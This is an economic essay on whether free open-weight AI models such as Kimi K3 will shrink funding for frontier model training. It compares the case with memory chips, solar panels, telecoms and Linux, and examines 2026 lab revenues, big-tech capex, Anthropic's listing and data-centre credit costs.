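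AI labs have fewer alternatives than drug companies, which can move research from one disease to another or from chemical drugs to biologics. A lab's most direct way to avoid competition from open models is to train a more capable model, so if labs respond as drug companies did, they could shift research toward the frontier. They could also put the money into applications, which would leave less for training. A drug company can cut its budget field by field, but one large training run serves nearly every market a lab sells to, so a lab that loses routine work to open models can't cancel just the part of the run that served it.

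Growing demand makes the American import result harder to apply to frontier AI. As their sales shrank, those manufacturers did less research than they would have without Chinese competition, whereas Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, despite the spread of open models. But the manufacturers' R&D was rising too, and a lab whose budget doubles every year could likewise be spending less than it would without open models. Nobody can tell from the budget alone. Autor and colleagues could compare hundreds of companies with different exposure to imports, but there are only a few frontier labs, and open models compete with all of them.

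The processor study gives some reason to expect competition to help. Many AI customers are new, and in Goettler and Gordon's model a steady supply of new customers favours two competitors over a monopolist. Most customers of closed labs also pay for each use, so they don't own last year's model the way they own last year's processor. Open weights are more like processors, since anyone who downloads them can keep using them indefinitely. A closed lab has to improve on those free models to make a sale. Intel likewise had to improve on its old chips, but it had already been paid for them.

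The idea of trapped factors may fit AI better than it fits manufacturing. If open models took many of Anthropic's customers, the company would still have to pay for the computing capacity it has contracted for, and it could use some of that capacity to train another model at little extra cost. This mechanism is plausible, but it has little statistical support, given the doubts about the European patent results.

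The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that weaker companies retreat first. This pattern appears in both the American import data and the drug data, and the widening gaps in British industries fit it. If it does carry over, cheap open models would reduce the number of companies training frontier models before they did much to slow the leaders. In the drug data, companies stopped starting new projects much sooner than they abandoned advanced ones, so early signs of a shock like Kimi K3 should appear more in the training runs that labs were still planning in July 2026 than in those already under way.

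The sizes of the effects in these studies don't carry over to AI, partly because AI labs pay for research differently. Between 1993 and 2004, Intel spent 11% of its revenue on R&D and AMD spent 20%. OpenAI's R&D spending in the months before GPT-5's launch was about five sixths of its revenue in the four months after. A company that spends a tenth of its revenue on research can lose many sales and still afford the same programme. But a lab that spends most of its revenue on research needs outside money even when sales are good, so its budget also depends on what investors expect.

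## Memory chips, solar panels, telecoms and Unix after their prices fell

Memory chips, solar panels, telecoms and Unix servers all lost much of their price or margin while the technology still needed expensive development. When sales no longer pay for a company's research, another source may fund it. The histories of single industries can identify that source, which averages over hundreds of companies rarely do. A natural hypothesis is that research continued where a state or a company with other profits kept paying for it, and shrank where suppliers had to fund it from the product's own margin.

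### Memory chips

In the 1970s Intel led the market for DRAMs, the chips used as a computer's working memory, and EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. Japanese companies then learned to make both more cheaply. Intel's share of DRAM sales fell from over 80% to 2–3% by 1984, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*.

Prices collapsed soon afterwards. Tedium (2016) reports that a 256-kilobit DRAM chip sold for $8.95 in January 1985 and $2.95 in September. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) describes how Japanese companies cut EPROM prices by 90% in nine months. The price of Intel's most advanced EPROM fell from $30 to about $3, well below what it cost to make. Computer makers had ordered too many chips during the shortage of 1983–84, and they stopped buying just as new factories opened.

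American chip makers accused Japanese companies of selling at a loss to drive them out. The FTC's *Prehearing Brief on the final antidumping determination* notes that the US Commerce Department had found many sales in Japan below the cost of production. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, showed that such sales don't prove an intent to drive out rivals. In his simulation of an industry where costs fall with experience and each product soon becomes obsolete, prices dropped below average cost for part of a chip's life even when no company was trying to ruin another.

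Intel's revenue fell by 16% in 1985 and its profit almost disappeared, yet it raised R&D spending to $195 million, or 14.3% of revenue. In 1986 it lost $173 million and raised R&D spending again, to $228 million. That was 18% of revenue, according to the shareholder letter for 1986, which the blogger KG reprinted with notes in *Letter #15*. Over the two years Intel closed eight plants and reduced its workforce by 7,200.

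None of the extra money went to DRAMs. In November 1984, when DRAMs made up 5% of its sales, Intel decided not to manufacture a new one that its engineers had just finished, and it stopped investing in the technology. Most other American producers left the DRAM market in 1985. Intel put its engineers on microprocessors. It had licensed other manufacturers to make its earlier chips but refused to do so for its new 386. In 1987 its revenue grew by 51% and it earned $248 million.

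DRAMs kept improving. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in 1984 and 1985 Hitachi, Toshiba, two American companies and Japan's state telephone company presented one-megabit chips of a new design, with four times the capacity of the chip whose price was collapsing. Around the same time, manufacturers began building memory cells in three dimensions to fit more onto each chip. By 1987 Japanese companies had 80% of the market.

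The Japanese state had helped to start this research but was paying for less of it by the time prices fell. According to Flamm, the trade ministry and the telephone company launched large research programmes in 1975 and 1976, aimed mainly at mass-producing DRAMs. The most visible subsidy had ended by 1980, although the telephone company continued to provide some support. The losses in the 1985 slump therefore fell mostly on the manufacturers. NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu were large electronics companies that used memory chips in their own equipment, so they had other income and a reason to keep making the chips.

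After the Americans left, prices recovered sharply, with spot prices in the United States roughly quadrupling in the first months of 1988. Flamm gives three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. Producers may have misjudged demand, they may have colluded, or they may have been short of capacity because the Japanese government had pressed them to cut output and investment under a 1986 trade agreement that set minimum prices. When a chip maker leaves the market, the loss of its capacity helps the survivors raise prices, but when a developer of open models goes out of business, other companies can keep selling access to the weights it published.

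Japanese producers later lost their lead to Korean ones. *The Fab visualizations*, an online history, describes Korean companies flying in Japanese engineers at weekends to teach production methods. Prices also kept crashing. The spot price of a 16-megabit DRAM fell from over $50 to under $10 between early 1995 and the end of 1996, according to *Prior DRAM cycles*. Texas Instruments sold its DRAM business to Micron in 1998. In 2001 creditors, including state-owned banks, rescued Korea's Hynix. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now make most of the world's DRAM. Chips continued to hold more data throughout these crashes.

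### Solar panels

The international price of solar panels fell by more than 75% between 2009 and 2012. Knowledge at Wharton attributes the first part of the fall to overcapacity, larger factories, cheaper raw material and the financial crisis, which cut off credit to the developers who buy panels.

Governments had encouraged the overcapacity by subsidizing demand and offering manufacturers credit. Fischer (2012), writing for the German Development Institute, explains that German subsidies for installing panels meant Chinese manufacturers could expect comfortable margins. Once these companies had mastered the technology around 2008, entrepreneurs and local officials imported production lines and built far more capacity than they turned out to need. The state-owned China Development Bank gave 12 manufacturers credit lines of about $43.2 billion, according to CleanTechnica's *China Solar Inc.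 Trade Battles Intensify* (2012). The companies may have borrowed much less, since a credit line only sets a limit.

This support did more to preserve the industry than to preserve individual companies. Suntech was the world's largest supplier of panels in 2011, and a development company owned by its home city, Wuxi, had put tens of millions of dollars into it (Ball, *China's Solar-Panel Boom and Bust*). In 2013, eight Chinese banks pushed Suntech's main operating company into bankruptcy (Evertiq, *The Rise and Fall of Suntech*). More than 350 Chinese companies in the solar supply chain stopped operating in 2012 (PV Tech, *ENF*, 2013).

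Solyndra, an American company that made solar panels from a thin film of materials other than silicon, went bankrupt despite public support. Investors had put in $1 billion, and the US government had guaranteed a $535 million loan that paid for a factory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra’s Bankruptcy*. Scientific American's *Solyndra* concluded that the company's technology could not compete after the price of ordinary panels fell by 27%. Cheap silicon panels thus made it harder to fund alternatives to silicon, even ones that might eventually have been better.

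Silicon panels kept getting more efficient. A typical commercial panel converted about 15% of sunlight into electricity in 2010 and more than 20% by the early 2020s. One of the main improvements, a better design for the back of the cell, came from research at the University of New South Wales in the 1980s, long before Chinese factories adopted it. Public money funded the research, and manufacturers later borrowed to build the factories that used the design.

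The same thing happened in the glut of the 2020s. Panel prices roughly halved in 2023, when factories could make about twice as many panels as the world was installing. LONGi, one of the largest Chinese manufacturers, lost about 8.6 billion yuan in 2024. That same year it announced a laboratory cell that was 34.6% efficient, with a layer of another material added to exceed the efficiency silicon can reach alone.

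Solar manufacturers can improve a cell in small steps, many of them on existing production lines, so a company that is losing money can often afford the next step. Credit for factories also indirectly funds some of what manufacturers learn about making better cells. An AI lab can make some improvements to a finished model cheaply too, but it has to pay for most of a frontier training run before it knows how good the result will be.

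### Telecoms

For decades, American telephone customers paid for Bell Labs, the Bell System's research arm, through a levy on the revenue of local telephone companies. Regulators approved the levy, which supported work on the transistor, the laser and fibre-optic communication. In 1984 the government broke up the Bell monopoly, and long-distance prices fell rapidly over the next twenty years.

Telecoms research grew at first as prices fell. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) cites figures showing that R&D spending at the companies descended from Bell rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, while their research staff grew from about 1,200 to a peak of about 1,920 in 1997. Research could grow while prices fell because telecoms was expanding, and new telephone and internet companies were buying a lot of equipment to build their networks.

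That spending collapsed when the internet bubble burst. The industry had built far more capacity than it could sell and had run up debts on the order of several trillion dollars. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in the 1990s with most of Bell Labs, made equipment for these networks. As the slump began, its head of corporate strategy told Computerworld that Lucent would keep supporting research at 11% of revenue, about $4 billion that year. But a fixed share offers little protection when revenue collapses. According to The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*, Lucent cut R&D by 34% in fiscal 2002, to $2.3 billion, even as R&D rose from 16% of revenue to 19%. Those percentages imply that revenue fell by about 45%.

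Core long-term research at Bell Labs shrank from 1,000 people in 1999 to 500. Some of those who left went with divisions that Lucent spun off or sold, so the industry lost fewer researchers than Bell Labs did. AT&T, which had kept about a quarter of the original research group, cut its research funding from close to $140 million in 2001 to under $60 million in 2004.

Responsibility for research had by then passed largely from telephone companies to equipment makers, and the National Research Council thought this made funding more volatile. Telephone companies buy equipment mainly when they are growing. Suppose they spend $1 on new equipment for every $1 of extra annual revenue. If their revenue grows by $10 billion one year and $5 billion the next, equipment makers' sales halve, and so does the research budget of any equipment maker that spends a fixed share of sales on research. Venture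 capital for telecoms fell even faster, from nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000 to about $560 million a quarter two years later.

Some optical engineering moved to other companies. In 2008, Canada's Nortel started selling a new generation of optical equipment that recovered much more information from each light signal. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, but Ciena bought the optical business the following year and continued to develop it. Commercial networks kept getting faster, so this part of the frontier doesn't seem to have stalled.

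Long-term research fared worse. The National Research Council heard that 80% to 90% of the work at the former Bell laboratories now had short-term aims. Prominent researchers had moved to universities. The share of papers by industry authors in a leading communications journal fell from about 70% in 1970 to about 7% in 2003. This decline began before the crash, so the crash can't explain all of it, and companies may also have become less willing to publish. *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Physics Today, 2008) reported former staff saying that basic physics research there was dead.

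The council warned that the full damage might not show for years, because the industry was still using ideas from earlier decades. Strong new products a few years after a crash are therefore weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. Infrastructure spending is an even poorer guide to the state of research. IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs* notes that telecoms companies spend over $350 billion a year on capital investment but comparatively little on R&D.

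### Unix and Linux

Advocates of open models usually prefer examples from software, where free products have coexisted with rich companies for decades. Kristian Stout cited Linux for this reason. In *Open-source communism*, continuouswritting makes a similar argument against Dean Ball, saying that Google, Microsoft and Meta had no trouble raising capital while they developed programming languages that anyone could use.

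IBM, Sun Microsystems and Hewlett-Packard each sold their own version of Unix, along with expensive servers. Linux, which follows the design of Unix, was free. Unix systems' share of the world's server revenue fell from close to half at the height of the dot-com boom to perhaps 15% by 2013, according to AIwire (2013). Linux was only part of the cause of this decline, because Microsoft's Windows also competed with Unix.

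In December 2000 IBM announced it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. It planned to support Linux on all its servers and to sell software and services for it (Tech Insider's *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*). One customer, a drug-research company that bought a Linux supercomputer, spent half of a multimillion-dollar contract on consulting and software, DQ India reported. IBM could afford to help give away the operating system because it expected to earn more from the servers, software and services it sold alongside it.

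IBM's billion dollars is a poor measure of what Linux cost to develop. Vaughan-Nichols, in *IBM and Linux*, found that it also covered marketing, sales and advertising, and industry analysts told him some of it went to AIX, IBM's own version of Unix. IBM would not give a breakdown. An IBM executive said the company had recouped most of the money within a year through sales of software and systems, which a commentator in eWeek found hard to believe. Even if the return was smaller, IBM thought the investment worth continuing and pledged another $1 billion in 2013.

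IBM contributed to Linux itself by adapting it to IBM's own machines, writing software to control hardware, and releasing a file system that could recover from crashes. IBM could judge each job separately by what it would earn. If adapting Linux to a new server costs $5 million and brings in $8 million of profit on server sales, the work is worthwhile even when competitors also benefit. Many companies making such decisions can together produce something that none of them would have paid for alone.

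A training run is harder to divide. Suppose ten companies would each earn $300 million more if they had a better free model, and training it costs $2 billion. The run would be worthwhile for the group, which would gain $3 billion, but no company would pay for it alone. They could contribute $200 million each, but if the other nine would go ahead without the tenth, it could keep its share and download the model anyway. The Linux arrangement would work for a training run if one company stood to gain more than $2 billion from it, or if the companies could agree in advance on who pays, but IBM's success doesn't show that they would.

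Programming languages are a weak analogy for the same reason. A small team can develop a language over many years, so Google or Microsoft doesn't need new investors to fund one. Their success in raising capital shows that giving away a product that costs little to develop need not hurt an otherwise profitable company, but not that investors would fund an expensive product whose main competitor is free.

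Sun had fewer products to sell alongside Linux, since it relied heavily on servers that ran Solaris, its own version of Unix. Its revenue fell from about $18 billion in fiscal 2001 to about $11 billion in fiscal 2004. Yet its R&D budget fell only from about $2.0 billion to $1.9 billion, and it released major improvements to Solaris in 2005. Large cash reserves from the boom let Sun keep spending while it waited for sales to recover. They never fully did, and Oracle bought the company in 2010.

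### Who kept paying

| Company or group | Other sources of money | Research after prices or sales fell |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese memory makers | Computers and electronics, earlier state programmes | Continued in DRAMs |
| Intel | Microprocessors | Ended in DRAMs, rose overall |
| Chinese panel makers | State and local credit | Efficiency rose although many companies failed |
| Lucent | Few outside telecoms equipment | Fell by a third in one year |
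| AT&T | Telephone revenue, also falling | Fell by more than half in three years |
| IBM | Servers, software and services | Continued in both Linux and its own Unix |
| Sun | Cash from the boom | Held nearly steady, then Oracle bought the company |

Lucent and AT&T fit the hypothesis best among the companies that cut research, and the Japanese memory makers and IBM among those that continued. Intel is the most instructive exception, because having another important product made it easier to abandon DRAMs by giving its engineers something more promising to work on. Profits from other products keep research going only if the company also needs the product whose price fell to improve. Japanese electronics companies put memory chips into their own equipment and IBM sold servers that ran Linux, but by 1985 Intel had little to gain from being good at DRAMs.

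Intel and Sun also show that a company can keep funding research for several years while its main business is under heavy pressure. Both relied on new products to recover. Intel succeeded with microprocessors that had no equivalent at a tenth of the price, but Sun failed. A well-funded AI lab could likewise keep training larger models long after open competitors had made its existing ones unprofitable, so steady spending in the first year or two after a price shock would not rule out an effect.

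Technical progress held up better than the companies did. Memory chips, silicon solar panels and commercial optical networks all kept improving, usually because another company took over the work or already led it. But four well-known industries are too few to establish a general rule, and people remember these technologies partly because they succeeded. Losses such as an abandoned thin-film design or a closed physics group are harder to count.

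Memory is probably a closer parallel to frontier AI than Linux is, because each new generation of chips needed a large investment before it earned anything. That investment continued through repeated price crashes, but only three large producers were left making it. They could charge for every chip they made, and when competitors left the market, prices recovered enough to help pay for the next factory. By contrast, an AI lab that outlasts its open competitors would still have to compete with the models they had already released, until those became obsolete.

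## Who pays for frontier training, and what they did after two price shocks

A lab can keep training models that don't earn back their cost as long as someone else covers the difference. Premise 3 is that these funders will spend less once open models reduce the return. Some of them get their money back only if labs profit from selling models. Others make their profits on chips, advertising or online shopping, so they depend less on token prices.

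### Where the money comes from

Cheap models reduce the labs' own revenue first. Anthropic's sales roughly covered its costs in the first nine months of 2026, but OpenAI's fell far short. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Revenue therefore covered just under half of its spending, excluding $2.6 billion of shares for employees. Any further money OpenAI loses to price cuts has to come from investors or from spending cuts.

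Venture capital funds have supplied much of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. A venture fund can back a lab that isn't yet profitable, but it must eventually sell its shares to someone who expects large profits later. The funds' own investors have accepted years of small payouts while waiting for huge stock market listings. Axios suggests that these investors could lose patience even if the labs prove to be good investments but not exceptional ones, so an open model could shrink a lab's next funding round without ruining the lab.

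Much of this money comes from companies that sell computing to the labs. Of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese investment company SoftBank $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Newcomer's *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* cites a PitchBook estimate that corporate investors accounted for almost 90% of the venture money going into AI companies. This estimate is probably too high. PitchBook attributes $189 billion to Nvidia this year alone, over six times Nvidia's commitment to OpenAI, so it seems to have counted the full value of each round that a company joined.

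A supplier can profit from such an investment even if the lab disappoints. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes a deal in which OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips in return for financing. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect paid $3 billion for the shares, so it profits unless they lose more than 70% of their value. This calculation assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. During a shortage, the chip maker could have sold them to another customer, so the shares in effect cost it the full $10 billion.

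Public shareholders became a large source of funding in November, when Anthropic listed. The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies that design, make or rent out chips (Anthropic, 2026). Those proceeds and the cash it held in September total nearly $250 billion. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. At 25 times annual profit, that valuation would require earnings of $60 billion a year, close to the company's entire revenue at the third-quarter rate. Shareholders' returns therefore depend heavily on future profits from selling models. Index funds don't weigh those prospects, because they buy whatever joins the index they track. They were likely to take about 28% of the shares on offer, according to an estimate in Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market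 debut ever*.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend more on AI than any lab does, mostly on data centres and chips. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that profits from advertising, retail and consumer products support that spending. These profits are no longer enough. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. The companies have borrowed to make up the difference. *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (UA.News) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that large cloud companies had issued $296 billion of debt in 2026 by early November.

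The cloud companies also depend on the labs as customers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If open models took Anthropic's customers, its suppliers might not receive all of that money, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic would also lose value. The International Monetary Fund has warned that such ties could produce a "triple whammy" of falling shares, debts that are harder to repay and revenue that never arrives (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*). A cloud company is partly protected, however, because it can rent the same chips to someone running an open model.

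Lenders have no share in a lab's success, so they care mainly about whether the borrower can repay. Many lend to companies that build data centres and rent them out, and the safety of such a loan depends on who has signed the lease. Repayment depends indirectly on model sales if the tenant is a lab, and on advertising revenue if the tenant is Meta.

### After DeepSeek-R1

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares lost about 17% of their value, or about $600 billion. The four large companies kept increasing their spending anyway. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024. According to a Financial Times count, they spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, after the first quarter of 2026, planned to spend about $725 billion that year. The labs also did well. The Axios writer had suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level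 event" for venture firms that had staked everything on frontier labs, but has since conceded that it is fair to call him alarmist.

R1 is a poor test of Dean Ball's argument. The fear then was of a surplus of chips, whereas Ball's argument depends on customers leaving a closed lab for a free model, and Cloutier and colleagues say hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work. By contrast, they think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese open model, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. In 2025, then, funders faced frightening news but little loss of revenue. Their reaction suggests that they don't cut spending because of a bad week on the stock market, but it doesn't show what they would do if revenue fell.

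### After Kimi K3

K3 was a more serious threat, and investors sold shares in the companies they thought it would hurt. Alphabet's shares fell 10% in the days after its debut, and Microsoft's and Amazon's also fell, according to Hindustan Times' *Open-weight AI won’t crimp demand for picks and shovels*. Alphabet sells its own closed models, which were already somewhat behind the frontier, so cheaper rivals could take its customers. Yet Alphabet and Amazon raised their spending plans that month. Fitzgerald's table shows how the plans changed over the year.

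| Capex planned for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | at least 140 (estimate) | at least 640 |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The July increases are weak evidence by themselves, because companies take months to settle such plans and K3 was only days or weeks old. The October plans are stronger evidence. By then executives had watched open models take most of the traffic on the big marketplaces, and they still left their plans almost unchanged. Microsoft cut $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies also expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined total will probably reach $1 trillion.

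On 29 October Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, and the company lost nearly $500 billion of market value, more than it had in the days after K3. Love and Soper attribute this to slower growth in search advertising and the cost of the AI build-out, and don't mention open models. Alphabet still kept its plan for the year. A fall in share price evidently doesn't force a company like this to cut spending in the same quarter, so the 10% drop in July was unlikely to predict what Alphabet would do. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, is a more extreme case. Its shares had fallen 49% from their peak by early August, yet it plans to raise its capex from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to the Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

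Labs that raise money from outside investors should be more sensitive to price shocks. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion in May. TechCentral.ie reports that by mid-August, a month after K3, shareholders were suggesting $2 trillion. Slower revenue growth lowered expectations to about $1.5 trillion in October, and by early November potential buyers were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion (Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026)). But investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and the price on the first day of trading implied a value of around $2 trillion.

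Anthropic's prospectus warned these investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow, and that substantially all of the company's revenue comes from its AI tools. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note written before the listing, offered one reason to discount the danger. A lead on benchmarks fades within six to twelve months, but customers who have built Claude into their software and compliance procedures can't replace it as easily. The Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset that cut, which would also raise a lab's inference costs tenfold unless inference became cheaper to run.

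OpenAI's autumn funding round comes closest to what premise 3 predicts. The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by 12 November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation cannot have been the main obstacle, because raising $30 billion would have meant selling about 2.4% of the company instead of 2.1%, which OpenAI could have done if enough investors had wanted to buy. The missing $15 billion would have covered about four months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

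Reports attributed the smaller round to a slump in AI shares, fears of overspending on data centres, and possible new obstacles to building them after the midterm elections. Open models may have contributed to the fear of overspending, since a data centre is worth less if its tenants can't charge much for what they produce. But Anthropic sells similar products and competes with the same open models, and investors wanted more of its shares than they could get. A difference between the two labs, such as OpenAI's much larger losses, explains the smaller round better than a threat they share. Even at the reduced price, OpenAI was worth 47% more than in March, before K3.

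Developers of open models were also raising money. Newcomer reports that Moonshot was in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation within days of announcing K3, and Nairametrics reports that DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round in October. DeepSeek's round is small next to the $118 billion that Anthropic raised from its listing and private sale. But if these companies use the money to catch up faster, closed labs will have less time to earn back their training costs, which will make their next request for money harder to justify.

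### Why borrowing became expensive

Lenders became more cautious in the autumn than other funders did. The clearest example is their treatment of CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy Nvidia chips and rents them to other companies. Its credit was improving in the first half of 2026. In June, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reported that a developer building a data centre for CoreWeave had borrowed $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% the previous November. CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds, issued that month, yielded 9.675%. By mid-October they yielded about 15% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026), and in early November one issue passed 16%. *CoreWeave bond purchase* (ABC Money, 2026) reported that the company told investors it would not issue more unsecured bonds at such yields and would rely partly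 on prepayments from customers.

Interest rates rose for everyone. The average yield on bonds from risky companies reached 8.41% in October, its highest in 18 months (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026)). But CoreWeave's yield had risen by about 5.3 percentage points since June. The general rise could explain all of that only if the average had been about 3.1% in June, which is implausibly low for risky companies. Lenders must have come to see CoreWeave itself, or AI data centres in general, as riskier.

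Higher interest rates could still have caused part of that greater risk. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, so each additional percentage point of interest would cost it $356 million a year if it had to refinance everything. It was already losing $709 million a quarter. A rise in rates that would barely affect a company with little debt could therefore make CoreWeave much more likely to default.

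The timing also fits interest rates better than open models. According to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on 14 October, when bad inflation figures made another rate rise look more likely. In a single day, the annual cost of insuring its debt against default jumped from about 6% of the amount insured to over 10%. K3 had been on sale for three months by then. Other bad news arrived that autumn. Shares in chip and data-centre companies fell when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had thought. Goldman Sachs estimated that local moratoriums could affect 45% of planned US data-centre capacity.

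Investors' choices between companies also suggest that they worried more about debt and overbuilding than about open models. Open models compete with the labs that sell closed ones, but running them still requires chips. If open models had been the main worry, investors should have sold the labs and kept the companies that supply computing. In the autumn many did roughly the opposite. Brad Gerstner said his firm Altimeter, an early investor in Anthropic, had trimmed its holdings in chips and data centres but requested shares in Anthropic's listing (WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026)). This evidence isn't conclusive, because labs that lost their profits to open models could also default on their computing contracts, but in that case the labs' shareholders would normally suffer losses before their suppliers did.

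Even CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply when a contract with a strong customer backed the loan. In early December it sold a $4.35 billion loan, secured by chips it was using to fulfil a contract with Meta, at three percentage points above the benchmark rate. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion (聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*). Lenders were evidently still willing to lend against AI chips. However, Meta could pay its rent from advertising revenue even if nobody made money from models, so the loan is weak evidence of how lenders would treat a data centre whose only tenant was a struggling lab.

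More expensive credit raises the cost of training, but by a smaller percentage than the rise in yields. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years. At 10% interest it pays $2.64 billion a year, and at 15% it pays $2.98 billion. If it passes on the whole increase, the lab renting the chips pays about 13% more. A refusal to lend does more damage, because the company then can't buy the chips. Two other data-centre businesses abandoned or postponed share sales in October, so some capacity may arrive late or never. A lab could then have less computing power even if its own investors provided as much money as before.

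The effect of K3 became even harder to read from market prices in late November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that the market dropped so much that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. CoreWeave's 2032 bonds traded below 72 cents on the dollar around that time and were back above 79 cents by early December.

### The spending that nobody can observe

The AI researcher Eric Jang has objected that companies may want to spend more on capex as models become more capable, even if they earn less on each token. A model that can finish a week of engineering work is worth running on far more chips than one that only answers questions. The figures since 2024 fit this well. The four largest spenders nearly tripled their annual capex while the price of a given level of capability collapsed.

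Spending can rise and still be lower than it would have been without open models. Suppose the four companies would have spent $800 billion in 2026 without open models but actually spend $730 billion. Open models would then have cut their spending by about 9%, even though it rose by $320 billion that year. Nobody can observe what the companies would have spent, and every frontier lab has open rivals, so none can serve as a comparison.

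The companies' plans from shortly before K3 are the best available substitute. After the first quarter, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. In October they still planned to spend $720–740 billion, so K3 probably had little effect on their 2026 spending. This comparison is weak evidence about later years, because contracts already determine a large part of the spending. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for the year.

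Demand for computing grew over the same months, though not necessarily because of training. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter (The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*). A company whose cloud sales are growing that fast has good reason to build data centres even if it expects frontier models to be a poor investment.

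Capex could therefore rise while frontier training shrinks. Suppose companies spend $700 billion in a year, $140 billion on capacity for training and $560 billion on capacity for inference. If open models then halved training spending, but lower prices increased inference spending by 30%, total capex would rise by 14%, to $798 billion, even though Ball would be right about training. Companies can also move chips between the two uses, so outsiders couldn't reliably tell how the spending is split.

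Shortages can also hide an effect. If a company wants $250 billion of chips and data centres but suppliers can deliver only $200 billion, it spends $200 billion. If open models reduce what it wants to $210 billion, it still spends $200 billion. The change would appear in shorter waiting lists or lower chip prices, but not in capex. Chips and electricity were scarce throughout 2026, so open models could have substantially reduced how much companies wanted to invest without yet reducing how much they spent.

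The missing comparison weakens both sides. Ball's argument is hard to refute with capex figures, because anyone who believes him can always claim that spending would otherwise have been higher. Labs' own training budgets would be a better test, especially for runs that they began planning after July 2026. Even those will be hard to interpret, because Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down for safety reasons (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), and a smaller budget could reflect that instead. Bank of America's analysts expect AI-related borrowing to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then fall by 23% in 2028. If they are right, the first real decline in funding will come about two years after K3, when many other things will have changed.

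## Investment as a bet on artificial general intelligence

A funder may keep paying for frontier training because it never expected to recover its money by selling the model. If AGI would be worth trillions of dollars to whoever builds it first, funding a training run improves the chance of being first, and revenue in the meantime matters much less. Someone who thinks this way can accept that open models ruin labs' profits and still reject premise 3, that funders will respond by spending less.

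### Adding a prize to the calculation

On this view, a run is worth funding if:

profit from selling the model + (added chance of winning × value of the prize) > cost of the run

Profit here means gross profit. The added chance is how much this run raises the lab's chance of building AGI first. If that chance is 10% without the run and 10.2% with it, the run adds 0.2 percentage points.

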